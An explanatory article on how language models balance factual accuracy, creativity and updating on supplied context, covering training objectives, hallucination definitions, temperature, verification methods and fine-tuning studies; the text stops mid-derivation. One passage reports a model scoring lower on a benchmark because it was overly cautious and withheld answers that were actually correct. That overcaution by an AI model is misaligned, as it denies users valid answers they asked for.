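# Factual grounding, creativity and belief updating in language models

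## What does it mean for a model to be factual, creative or open to new information?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use the same model both for questions that need a true answer, such as the year of a treaty, and for tasks that don't, such as writing a bedtime story about a dragon. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, attributes part of the trouble with factual errors to this range of uses, since invention may be welcome in a creative task but is unwanted in a search for information. Developers therefore have to balance stating what is true against producing what is new. They also have to balance what a model learned in training against what someone tells it now, because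 a user may supply a new document that corrects what the model learned, or one that is wrong.

Nothing in the standard stages of training separates the treaty from the dragon.

### How training works

The basic exercise is next-word prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every word that could follow. (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make that word more probable. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, as

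L = E[ −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where the x's are the successive words of a training text, p is the model's probability for each word given the words before it, and E is the average over texts. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word at 0.01 adds 4.6. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" and "Arthur Conan Doyle was born in Edinburgh" enter this formula in the same way. Only one of them is about a real man, and the formula has no term for that.

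Pretraining is this exercise on an enormous scale. Many developers keep their data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which web pages make up 76.1% and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats, including creative writing, news articles, user reviews and spam. The pages don't come with these labels, so the researchers had to train a classifier to assign them. The labels only help developers decide how much of each format to include, and the Olmo 3 team sorted by topic and quality, not by format. The topic rules in *Organize the Web* place a book excerpt about a first date under "Social Life" rather than "Literature", which would put a novel in the same category as dating advice.

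OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining supplies only positive examples of fluent language, without labelling statements as true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pretraining objective leads to some errors even on error-free text, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn from other examples.

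A pretrained model continues a fairy tale as a fairy tale, not as an encyclopedia entry, because texts contain many cues to their genre and predicting text well depends on using them. But genre is an imperfect guide to truth. A hoax written in the style of a news agency, for example, has all the cues of real news.

Pretraining produces a program that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering requests. Instruction tuning closes much of the gap by training the model further on examples of requests and good responses. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning, and as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, it still uses the next-token loss, so only the texts differ. In a well-known early version, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses, and trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with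 human feedback*, 2022). The contractors classed about 57% of customers' prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. The request now gives the model a strong hint about whether invention is welcome. However, the individual sentences of the response still aren't marked as fact or invention, and the model would be trained to imitate any mistake in a contractor's demonstration.

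Preference training raises the probability of responses that people, or a reward model standing in for people, score higher. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From the rankings they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its loss for each pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

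where y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a much higher number. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high rewards. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Either way the judgment attaches to the whole response. If a charming answer contains one wrong date, nothing in its score points to the date. The priorities of the project mattered too: in training, helpfulness to the user came first, and labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

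Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a further training stage, comes closest to providing a truth label. A fixed rule checks each response and assigns it a reward of one or zero. This works for sums and code, but the reward still applies to the response as a whole, and a fixed rule can check few claims about treaties.

### Memory and context

A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can recall from its trained weights, with nothing supplied in the prompt. The *context* is everything supplied at the time of use, such as documents, search results, the date and the user's words. Parametric knowledge can be false, despite its name, and it goes out of date. Every model has a *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer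 Olympics. That answer was correct at the cutoff but became false in the summer of 2024.

A *knowledge conflict* is a case in which the context contradicts a model's parametric knowledge. Some of the literature uses the term more broadly. The taxonomy in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) also includes clashes between two supplied documents, and cases where a model gives different answers to the same question in different words. Those unstable answers are a problem for experiments, because a context cannot contradict a model that has no settled answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, therefore count something as a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer under every rewording they try and rejects the alternatives. *Context reliance* is how often a model follows the context when there is a conflict. Whether high context reliance is good or bad depends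 on what the context was and what the user wanted.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

An answer can go wrong against the world or against the context. *Factual accuracy* is agreement with the world. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true. Bang and colleagues invented a document according to which the most recent Summer Olympics took place in 2024, on Mars. A model with that document in front of it could produce any of these statements:

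| | The document supports it | The document does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The most recent Summer Olympics were in 2024." | "They took place in Paris." |
| **False** | "They took place on Mars." | "They took place in Cape Town." |

If the question is where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" can be the wrong answer even though it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes a more realistic example, in which the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998.

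Research on automatic summaries did much to clarify the distinction. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, and when that material came from outside the article, over 90% of it was wrong. Some of it was true, however. One system's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Their position seems right for a news digest, but in a summary of a witness statement one would surely want to leave out even true additions.

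People use the word "hallucination" for all of these cases, which blurs the differences between them. Kalai and colleagues mostly use it for plausible falsehoods, the bottom row of the table. *The Map of Misbelief* counts the answer "1998" as a hallucination even though it is true. Bang and colleagues leave factual error out of the definition, so the stale answer about Tokyo, though false, is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. The confusion also affects headline results. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their models were more truthful than GPT-3, the model they started from. One of their two measures was how often a model added information that was absent from the input, which their models did 21% of the time and GPT-3 did 41% of the time. That difference is a gain in faithfulness to the input, and it could have been the same if every input had been false.

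### Creativity, diversity and temperature

Definitions of creativity agree more closely. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) starts from two that researchers often cite. Runco and Jaeger require ideas to be original and effective, and Boden requires them to be new, surprising and valuable. Both combine novelty with fitness for purpose. Bown, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, recalls a supermarket's recipe app that proposed an "aromatic water mix", which was novel but would have produced chlorine gas.

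Boden distinguishes what is new to its maker from what is new in human history. Albalak and colleagues test only for the first kind of novelty, because they consider the second nearly impossible to check outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics.

Fitness depends on the task. A *divergent* task, such as continuing a story, has no single right answer. A *convergent* task, such as writing a program or solving a mathematical problem, requires an idea that meets fixed constraints. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) makes this distinction and equates usefulness with correctness in convergent tasks. A new proof with a gap therefore doesn't count as creative, so truth and creativity cannot simply be opposite ends of one scale. Bown similarly says that people can generate ideas freely without mistaking them for facts because they also evaluate what they generate.

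*Diversity* is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. It is only one part of creativity, because a hundred stories can differ from one another and still all be stale. *CreativityPrism* (2025) scored diversity and novelty separately, and a small model called OLMo2-7B ranked 7th on diversity but 16th on novelty, which means its outputs varied but were rarely unconventional. To avoid rewarding this kind of variety, Albalak and colleagues first discard responses that are poor or too close to a reference set of ordinary ones, then measure how much the rest differ. Without that first step, random strings of letters would score as highly diverse.

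The easiest way to get more diversity is to raise the *sampling temperature*, a setting at the time of use that involves no retraining. The model computes a score zᵢ for each candidate word i, and the program then draws a word with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Suppose a story has reached "The lighthouse keeper kept a" and just three words are available, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

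| Word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| diary | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| comet | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but neither changes the ranking of the words. At T = 2 the comet is nearly twelve times as likely as at T = 0.5, which may suit the story. The formula works the same way when the sentence is factual. If the sentence begins "The capital of Australia is" and the words are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with the same scores as before, the same change of temperature raises the chance of a false answer from 13% to 49%. Real models usually score a well-known capital much further ahead of its rivals, so the effect on accuracy in practice has to be measured by experiment.

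### One sentence, four tasks

Whether a model should go along with its context also depends on what the user is doing. For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "The capital of France is London."

Suppose a story opens by saying that London is the capital of France, and the user asks the model for the next paragraph. An ambassador who hurries to the French capital should arrive in London. Interrupting the story to say that the capital is really Paris would be accurate but wouldn't help the user. The premise holds only inside the story, though, so if the user asks which city to fly to for a weekend in the real French capital, the model should answer Paris.

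If a passage in a reading exercise gives London as the capital of France, and the question is which capital the passage gives, the correct answer is London. Adding a short note that the passage is mistaken does no harm, and a teacher might appreciate it, but answering only "Paris" would be a reading error.

Suppose a user says that the capital of France is London and asks how long the train takes from the capital to Lyon. The user wants a fact about the world, and the only evidence for London is the user's unsupported claim, which contradicts what a vast number of training documents agree on. The model should correct the mistake and give the travel time from Paris.

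The supposed news report, dated after the training cutoff, is a harder case. It announces that France has moved its capital to London. Countries do move their capitals, as Kazakhstan did in 1997, and parametric knowledge cannot include a move made after the cutoff, so training data that name Paris don't refute the report. Still, London is already the capital of another country, and a hoax or satire is far more likely than such a move. A good response relates what the report claims, points out the conflict, and withholds agreement until other sources confirm it. A report that named Lyon instead would need less evidence to be convincing. If the report named a new French prime minister and came from a decent newspaper, a model should probably accept it.

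*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) argues for a simpler rule, that relevant context should always take priority over parametric knowledge because the world keeps changing. This is a sensible design for a system that answers from vetted documents. Applied to these prompts, the rule gives London every time, which is right for the story and the exercise but wrong for the plain question, and it accepts the news report uncritically. The reverse rule, always trusting memory, gets the plain question right but fails on the story, the exercise and every real change since the cutoff.

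Whether to update an answer or keep it depends on the task as well as the evidence. Sun and colleagues therefore held the underlying fact constant and varied the task. They asked models to copy from a passage, answer from it alone, disregard it, or report both the passage's answer and their own. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more, which helped when they had to answer from the passage and hurt when they had to answer from memory.

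## Does making a model more factual make it less creative?

Measurements of what models write support only a limited trade-off between factuality and creativity, which appears with some methods and some definitions of creativity but not with others. Some researchers hold that any gain in factuality must reduce creativity. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call the two "fundamentally at odds" and express the claim as a formula. Others make milder claims. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, suggested that hallucinations might foster creativity, and *Position: Reframing Hallucination* (2026) argues that rigidly minimizing them suppresses the exploration that innovation needs.

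### An equation with the answer built in

Mohsin and colleagues write the trade-off as

A(θ) + α · C(θ) = κ

where θ stands for the model's weights, A is a measure of factual accuracy, C is a measure of creativity such as diversity or novelty, α is a positive number that weights creativity against accuracy, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ stays fixed, any change in creativity has to come out of accuracy:

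dA = −α · dC

If α = 0.5 and κ = 1, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 has a creativity of 0.4, and raising its creativity to 0.6 lowers its accuracy to 0.7.

The minus sign follows from the equation, which Mohsin and colleagues posit as a "natural framework" but do not derive. Their paper also offers proofs that any computable model will make some factual errors, but those proofs do not involve creativity.

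The equation implies a trade-off mainly because its equals sign places every model at the limit all the time. People usually write a budget as an upper limit, A + α · C ≤ κ, because nobody has to spend all of it. Under an upper limit, a badly trained model can improve both A and C, and only a model already at the limit must give up some of one to gain more of the other. One can explain away any counterexample to the equation by saying that κ has grown, but then the equation no longer predicts anything.

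Mohsin and colleagues also use the number α to mean two different things. In their formula, it is the amount of accuracy a model loses for each unit of creativity, which would be a property of the model. But they then let it depend on the task, with a low value for medical advice and a high one for fiction. Those values express a preference, and a user who cares more about originality doesn't change how much accuracy the model loses to achieve it.

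The result also depends on which measure of creativity the formula uses. If the measure counts only correct ideas, as it does in convergent tasks, a model that finds more new and valid proofs scores higher on both factuality and creativity.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model that produced only text from its training distribution would make no errors but would write nothing new. To improvise, they say, it has to produce improbable text, and some of that will be false. Both parts of this argument seem weak. Training text contains falsehoods (they put the share at 2 to 3% of the factual claims in common web scrapes), so a model can be wrong without writing anything new. Plenty of new sentences are also true. For example, few people can ever have written down the product of 48,271 and 9,306, and a model that gets it right has written something new and correct.

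Their discussion of uncertainty is more persuasive. A model may spread its probability over many next words because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because many continuations are equally good, as in a story. Sampling freely produces fabrication in the first case and welcome variety in the second. A fixed temperature treats both cases alike, so a developer who raises it to get more varied stories also gets more factual errors. This creates a real trade-off, but it comes from using one setting for everything, not from a limit on what the weights can hold.

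### What temperature does

How much a higher temperature increases factual errors depends on how sharply a model separates settled questions from open ones. In the Canberra example, where the right answer led by one point, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased the chance of a false capital from 13% to 49%. With a lead of ten points over each rival, the same change would increase that chance from almost zero to 1.3%. The scores in the lighthouse keeper example would stay the same, so the keeper would still get a comet 18.6% of the time.

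Raising the temperature may increase creativity less than people expect. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) tested the common belief that temperature controls creativity and found only a weak correlation between temperature and the novelty of a model's stories. Mohsin and colleagues cite this study in support of their trade-off, but it is rather thin evidence for it.

He and colleagues (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, later measured creativity and error together. They repeatedly asked a model questions that had several correct answers. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both the creativity score and the number of factual errors. They also compared the output of the model's layers. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which refines the output of the one below, and a provisional next word can be read from a middle layer. Creativity and error again tended to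 rise together.

They define creativity as the diversity of the correct answers, which they acknowledge is narrow. Suppose a model has to name a river in France ten times. At a low temperature it gives the Seine every time, for one distinct correct answer and no errors. At a higher temperature it gives the Seine five times, the Loire twice, and the Rhône, the Thames and the Danube once each, for three distinct correct answers and two errors.

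An advantage of this definition is that a false answer never counts as creative, so the link between creativity and error cannot come from mistaking errors for originality. A fairly simple explanation for the link is that looser sampling reaches further down the model's list of candidates, where it finds more right answers and more wrong ones. A model that knew more geography would name the Loire and the Rhône without also naming the Thames, so how many errors come with added variety depends on how much the model has learned. The experiment also has little bearing on fiction, since a story about a dragon has no correct answers to count.

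### Methods that reduce factual errors

Developers have more direct ways to reduce factual errors than lowering the temperature. If making a model more factual always made it less creative, each of these methods would reduce creativity. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three of them and expected to find this effect.

In chain of verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. If a draft biography gives a composer's birthplace as Vienna, one question would be where the composer was born, and the model would correct the draft if its answer was different.

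Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa) changes how a model chooses each word. At each step, it picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, then subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's. This favors words whose probability rose between the two layers. Suppose the earlier layer gives Canberra 10% and Sydney 40%, and the final layer gives them 50% and 40%. Canberra's probability has risen fivefold and Sydney's hasn't changed, so the subtraction makes Canberra five times as likely as Sydney, up from 1.25 times.

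Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. Banerjee and colleagues supplied the top three passages from a collection of coding tutorials, software documentation and programming solutions.

They measured creativity with two tests. One, NeoCoder, has 199 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and forbids a growing number of programming techniques, up to five. An AI judge lists the techniques in each solution. The convergent score is the share of solutions that pass every test case and avoid the forbidden techniques. The divergent score is the average share of a solution's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For example, a program with four techniques, one of them absent from the human solutions, scores 0.25. The formula does not require the program to work.

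CS4 has a model revise a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. Its convergent score multiplies the share of requirements met by a coherence rating. Its divergent score measures only how varied the wording is, by multiplying the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. A text that never repeats a two-word sequence scores 1.

Convergent scores hardly moved under any method. The table gives the changes in divergent scores, relative to the same model without the method.

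| Test and model | Verification | Layer contrast | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoCoder, LLaMA 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% |
| NeoCoder, LLaMA 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | down to −5% |
| NeoCoder, Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% |
| NeoCoder, Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% |
| CS4, LLaMA 1B | +5% to +8% | about −8% | not tested |
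| CS4, LLaMA 8B | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% | not tested |
| CS4, Mistral 7B | about +2% | −3% to −2% | not tested |

The largest model in the study, LLaMA 70B (70 billion weights), was tested only on programming. Layer contrast lowered its score by at most 1%, and retrieval raised it by up to 3%.

Verification raised divergent creativity in most models, layer contrast lowered it, and retrieval left it roughly unchanged. But the evidence that layer contrast lowers creativity is convincing only for stories. On the programming test, the scores of three of the five models changed by 1% or less, which is smaller than the changes under retrieval that Banerjee and colleagues count as no effect.

 

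The rise in creativity under verification is the result hardest to reconcile with a fixed budget, but it does not refute one. Banerjee and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy themselves and relied on earlier work for the claim that these methods reduce factual errors. A defender of the equation could therefore reply that verification did not improve accuracy on these tasks.

The effects may differ because verification gives the model a second look at its draft. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the verification questions open up alternatives, much as questioning helps people who are stuck on one idea. A second draft without the questions might have worked as well, but they did not test this.

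The researchers have more evidence about layer contrast. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether a program would be divergent. Activity in the early layers predicted this better than activity in the late ones. DoLa subtracts an early layer's scores, so it may also remove some of the variety. When the researchers instead amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent scores rose in LLaMA and Qwen-Coder and convergent scores did not fall. Each model needed its own probes, since those trained on LLaMA's output did not help Qwen-Coder.

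The null result for retrieval may be mostly due to poor search. Codeforces problems are framed as short stories, while the collection held tutorials and documentation, so the retrieved passages often lacked the algorithm a solution needed. Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how relevant the passages were. Documents with unfamiliar techniques might well have raised the divergent score.

In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) reports that a more formal check, using symbolic reasoning about explanations and constraints, caught more flawed reasoning and also increased the yield of feasible, non-trivial inventions. This fits Bown's point that people can generate ideas freely because they also evaluate them. Checking a finished draft doesn't interfere with how the model generates it, unlike layer contrast, which affects each word as it is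 generated.

### Unusual connections that have to be true

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) scored novelty and truth on the same outputs. Their benchmark, CREATE, has 931 questions that ask for as many chains of links as possible between two things. One asks how the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar is connected to a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 19 chains, 13 through his university, UCLA, and six through the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

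A chain earns between 1 and 5 points according to its least distinctive link. A link that at most ten people could share, such as having a particular stepfather, earns 5, and one that many thousands share earns 1. A chain with any false link earns nothing. The score for a whole set of chains, which Wadhwa and colleagues call creative utility, is

s = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ · qᵢ · dᵢ

where qᵢ is the points for chain i, dᵢ is its distance (from 0 to 1) from the most similar chain before it, and γ is the reader's patience. At a patience of 0.9, each further chain counts for 10% less than the one before. The chains go in whatever order makes the total highest.

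Suppose a model produces a chain worth 4 points, a completely different one worth 3, and a near copy of the 4-point chain at a distance of 0.1. The score is 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 × 0.1, or about 7.0. If the 3-point chain contains a false link, the score drops to about 4.4.

Wadhwa and colleagues then relaxed the truth requirement and counted chains in which at least a set share of the links was true. Creative utility fell as they raised that share. The drop was steepest between 0.5 and 0.7 because many chains have only two or three links. The scores below are for a patience of 0.9.

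| Model | All connected chains | Only wholly true chains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7 | 10.4 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.9 | 9.1 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 34% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 9.6 | 5.5 | 42% |

Some of this fall comes from how the score is calculated. A stricter filter only removes chains, and removing a chain cannot raise the best possible score, so no model could have scored higher under it. The size of the fall is more informative, because it shows how much of a model's apparent inventiveness depended on false links.

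Even the size is probably too large. An AI judge decided which links were true. On 346 links that one of the researchers had checked by web search, the judge caught 94% of the false ones, but almost half of the links it called false were true. It often made mistakes about obscure people and works, which unusual connections are likely to involve. The filter must therefore have removed some good chains along with the bad.

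Comparisons between models give little support to the idea that factuality and creativity trade off at a fixed rate. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that GPT-5 had lower utility than Claude Sonnet 4.6 before filtering but a higher share of true links, which looks like a trade-off. But Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same share of true links, 77% and 76%, and Gemini's unfiltered score was 40% higher. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were near the top without filtering and led under the strictest filter.

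Gemini 3.1 Pro came last among the leading models, partly because it was too cautious and left out answers that might be false. It gave 4.6 true chains per question, compared with its predecessor's 5.9, so it was leaving out good answers too.

GPT-4.1 also produced more variety without a higher temperature. Telling it to be creative raised its score for wholly true chains only from 9.4 to 9.9, but drawing several independent answers at the same temperature of 0.7 raised it to 16.0, with about three times as much text. Larger sets score higher by design, but the judge rated every chain that added to the total as true.

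### Ideas that nobody can check yet

CREATE rewards connections that someone could look up, but a new scientific idea often can't be looked up. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models invent 32,400 scientific concepts in three technical fields. They also collected 1,080 human judgments, and they characterized the concepts by novelty and verifiability. Among the concepts that nobody could verify against current evidence, they distinguished "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication".

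Creative synthesis made up only 4.7% of concepts, but the category persisted when Yan and colleagues changed the models, the fields, the way of generating concepts and the method of computing similarity between texts. Calling such a concept a hallucination can only mean that no evidence supports it yet, not that it is false.

To find out whether unsupported ideas can be any good, the researchers ran a recovery test, which checked whether models could arrive at scientific concepts from after their training cutoff that they could not simply have recalled. In controlled settings that called for combining ideas, the models came close. This is decent evidence that a model's unsupported ideas can be worth having, but weaker evidence that models will make discoveries this way. A test built around a concept that succeeded may already narrow the search, and a working scientist would still have to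 pick out the one promising candidate in 21.

The study also shows that a filter's effect on these concepts depends on what the developer counts as an error. Removing everything that lacks support would delete all of them, including any that later research would have confirmed, while removing only what the evidence contradicts would keep them.

### Where a trade-off appears

The trade-off is clearest when models answer the same factual question repeatedly, because a higher temperature produces more distinct correct answers but also more errors. Layer contrast also reduces the variety of wording in stories. In CREATE, utility falls as the truth requirement gets stricter, though this is partly built into how utility is defined. Verification caused no such loss on programs or stories in most of the models tested. None of the three methods changed convergent scores much, and these scores already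 depend on whether a solution works or a story meets its brief.

The evidence is thinner for fiction because these studies did not compare the quality of a model's stories with its accuracy on factual questions. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did so in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* by altering the internal activity of two small models, and found that accuracy on trivia rose when story scores fell. Mohsin and colleagues' equation is about a model's weights, which only training changes, but apart from the comparisons between different models, all of these experiments left the weights unchanged.

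## How do training weights move a model between fact and invention?

Temperature, verification and retrieval act on a finished model. Developers have more influence over the balance between fact and invention during training. They choose the texts the model learns from, the loss that scores its predictions, the rewards that score its responses, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Only the reward can contain a term for factuality or creativity, but the other choices also shift the balance.

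### Facts that appear once and facts that arrive late

How often a fact appears in the pretraining data strongly affects whether a model will get it right. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors. A pretrained model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit is close to zero for countries' capitals, which appear many times. The argument draws on an old statistical method that estimates how much a sample has missed from the share of it that appeared only once.

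Teaching a model new facts after pretraining can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong and the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

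Researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 questions whose answers it already knew and 8,000 whose answers it didn't. They then tested it on other questions it could answer before the training. During the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy ended at about 96%.

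Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows, since every training example comes with an answer. New facts might compete with old ones for limited room. Or they might interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly. The researchers trained a model on invented facts and varied the names. After learning that a made-up place called Bergadena is in Greece, the model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

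That is good evidence for interference. If the cause were limited capacity, it should have shown up by a million facts. If the cause were a tendency to answer whether or not the model knows the answer, codes should have done as much damage as names. But the test covers only questions the model could once answer, and that tendency may still explain why models guess at questions they could never answer.

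One way to limit the forgetting of old facts is to update only the attention layers, which carry information between words. This kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Self-distillation worked better. It adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard training, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On 15,000 ordinary instruction-tuning examples, where facts are incidental, accuracy on old facts fell by 7.4 points with standard training and 1.7 with self-distillation.

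In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, rather than the loss. They prove an upper limit on how much one step can damage existing abilities. The limit is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Unfamiliar facts produce a high loss, so the method lowers the learning rate for them. A loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a loss of 1.

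One experiment compared standard fine-tuning with the adaptive method by teaching a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights the biographies of 200 made-up authors. Standard fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on questions about the authors from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 13.9 points. The adaptive method raised accuracy to 83.3% and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points. Both methods made the model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, but the adaptive method did less damage.

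### A loss that covers more ground

Next-word training normally gives every word in the data the same weight. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, examine losses that don't. One family has the form

L = E[ −Σᵢ wᵢ · log pᵢ ], with wᵢ = pᵢ^(1−α)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the word that actually came next. At α = 1 every weight is 1, which gives the standard loss. At α = 1.4 a word with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 6.3 and a word at 0.5 gets 1.3, so training puts more effort into words the model finds surprising. An older loss called GOLD sets α to 0.5, which turns this round. The surprising word gets a weight of 0.1 and the likely one 0.7.

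Verine and colleagues score the results by precision and recall. For stories, precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible compared with a set of reference stories, and recall is the share of the reference stories that the model's output covers. For programs, precision is the share that work, and recall is how much the success rate rises when the model gets 100 tries instead of one. Neither score measures factual accuracy, and a plausible story can be entirely false.

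The table gives results for OLMo 1B, a small open model. The loss in the last row leaves out words whose probability is already above a threshold.

| Loss | Stories: precision | Stories: recall | Programs: precision | Programs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.4 | 8.9 | 42.0 | 36.6 |
| Favors likely words (GOLD) | 99.3 | 0.2 | not given | not given |
| Favors surprising words (α = 1.4) | 54.2 | 11.9 | 30.1 | 46.1 |
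| Leaves out well-learned words | 81.3 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 48.1 |

A model trained with GOLD writes nearly the same safe story every time. Leaving well-learned words out of training made OLMo's stories more varied with almost no downside. In a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, the same idea raised recall from 8.1 to 19.0 but lowered precision from 77.4 to 59.9, and it ruined results when the task was writing programs.

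Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for these losses. At a typical point in a program, less than 0.1% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the probability, so flattening the distribution mostly makes unsuitable words more likely. Training for coverage first gives better results. The standard model's best recall on programs was 47, with a precision of 20, at a temperature of 1.6. The model trained at α = 1.4 reached a recall of 50 and a precision of 21 without changing the temperature.

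Some conflict between coverage and validity is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text. Unlike the equation that Mohsin and colleagues posited, this result has been proved. But it doesn't determine how much precision a model loses when its coverage improves, and in the table above that loss ranges from a tenth of a point to more than 35 points.

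### Rewards, and the penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning lets a developer put factuality and creativity into the objective directly. Suppose F(y) scores how factual an answer y is and C(y) how creative. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

E[ w_f · F(y) + w_c · C(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where w_f and w_c are the weights on the two rewards and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The last term is the penalty for drift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

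KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the answers' probabilities move away from where they started. The number β sets how much drift costs.

This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Write r(y) for the total reward, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The result is log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

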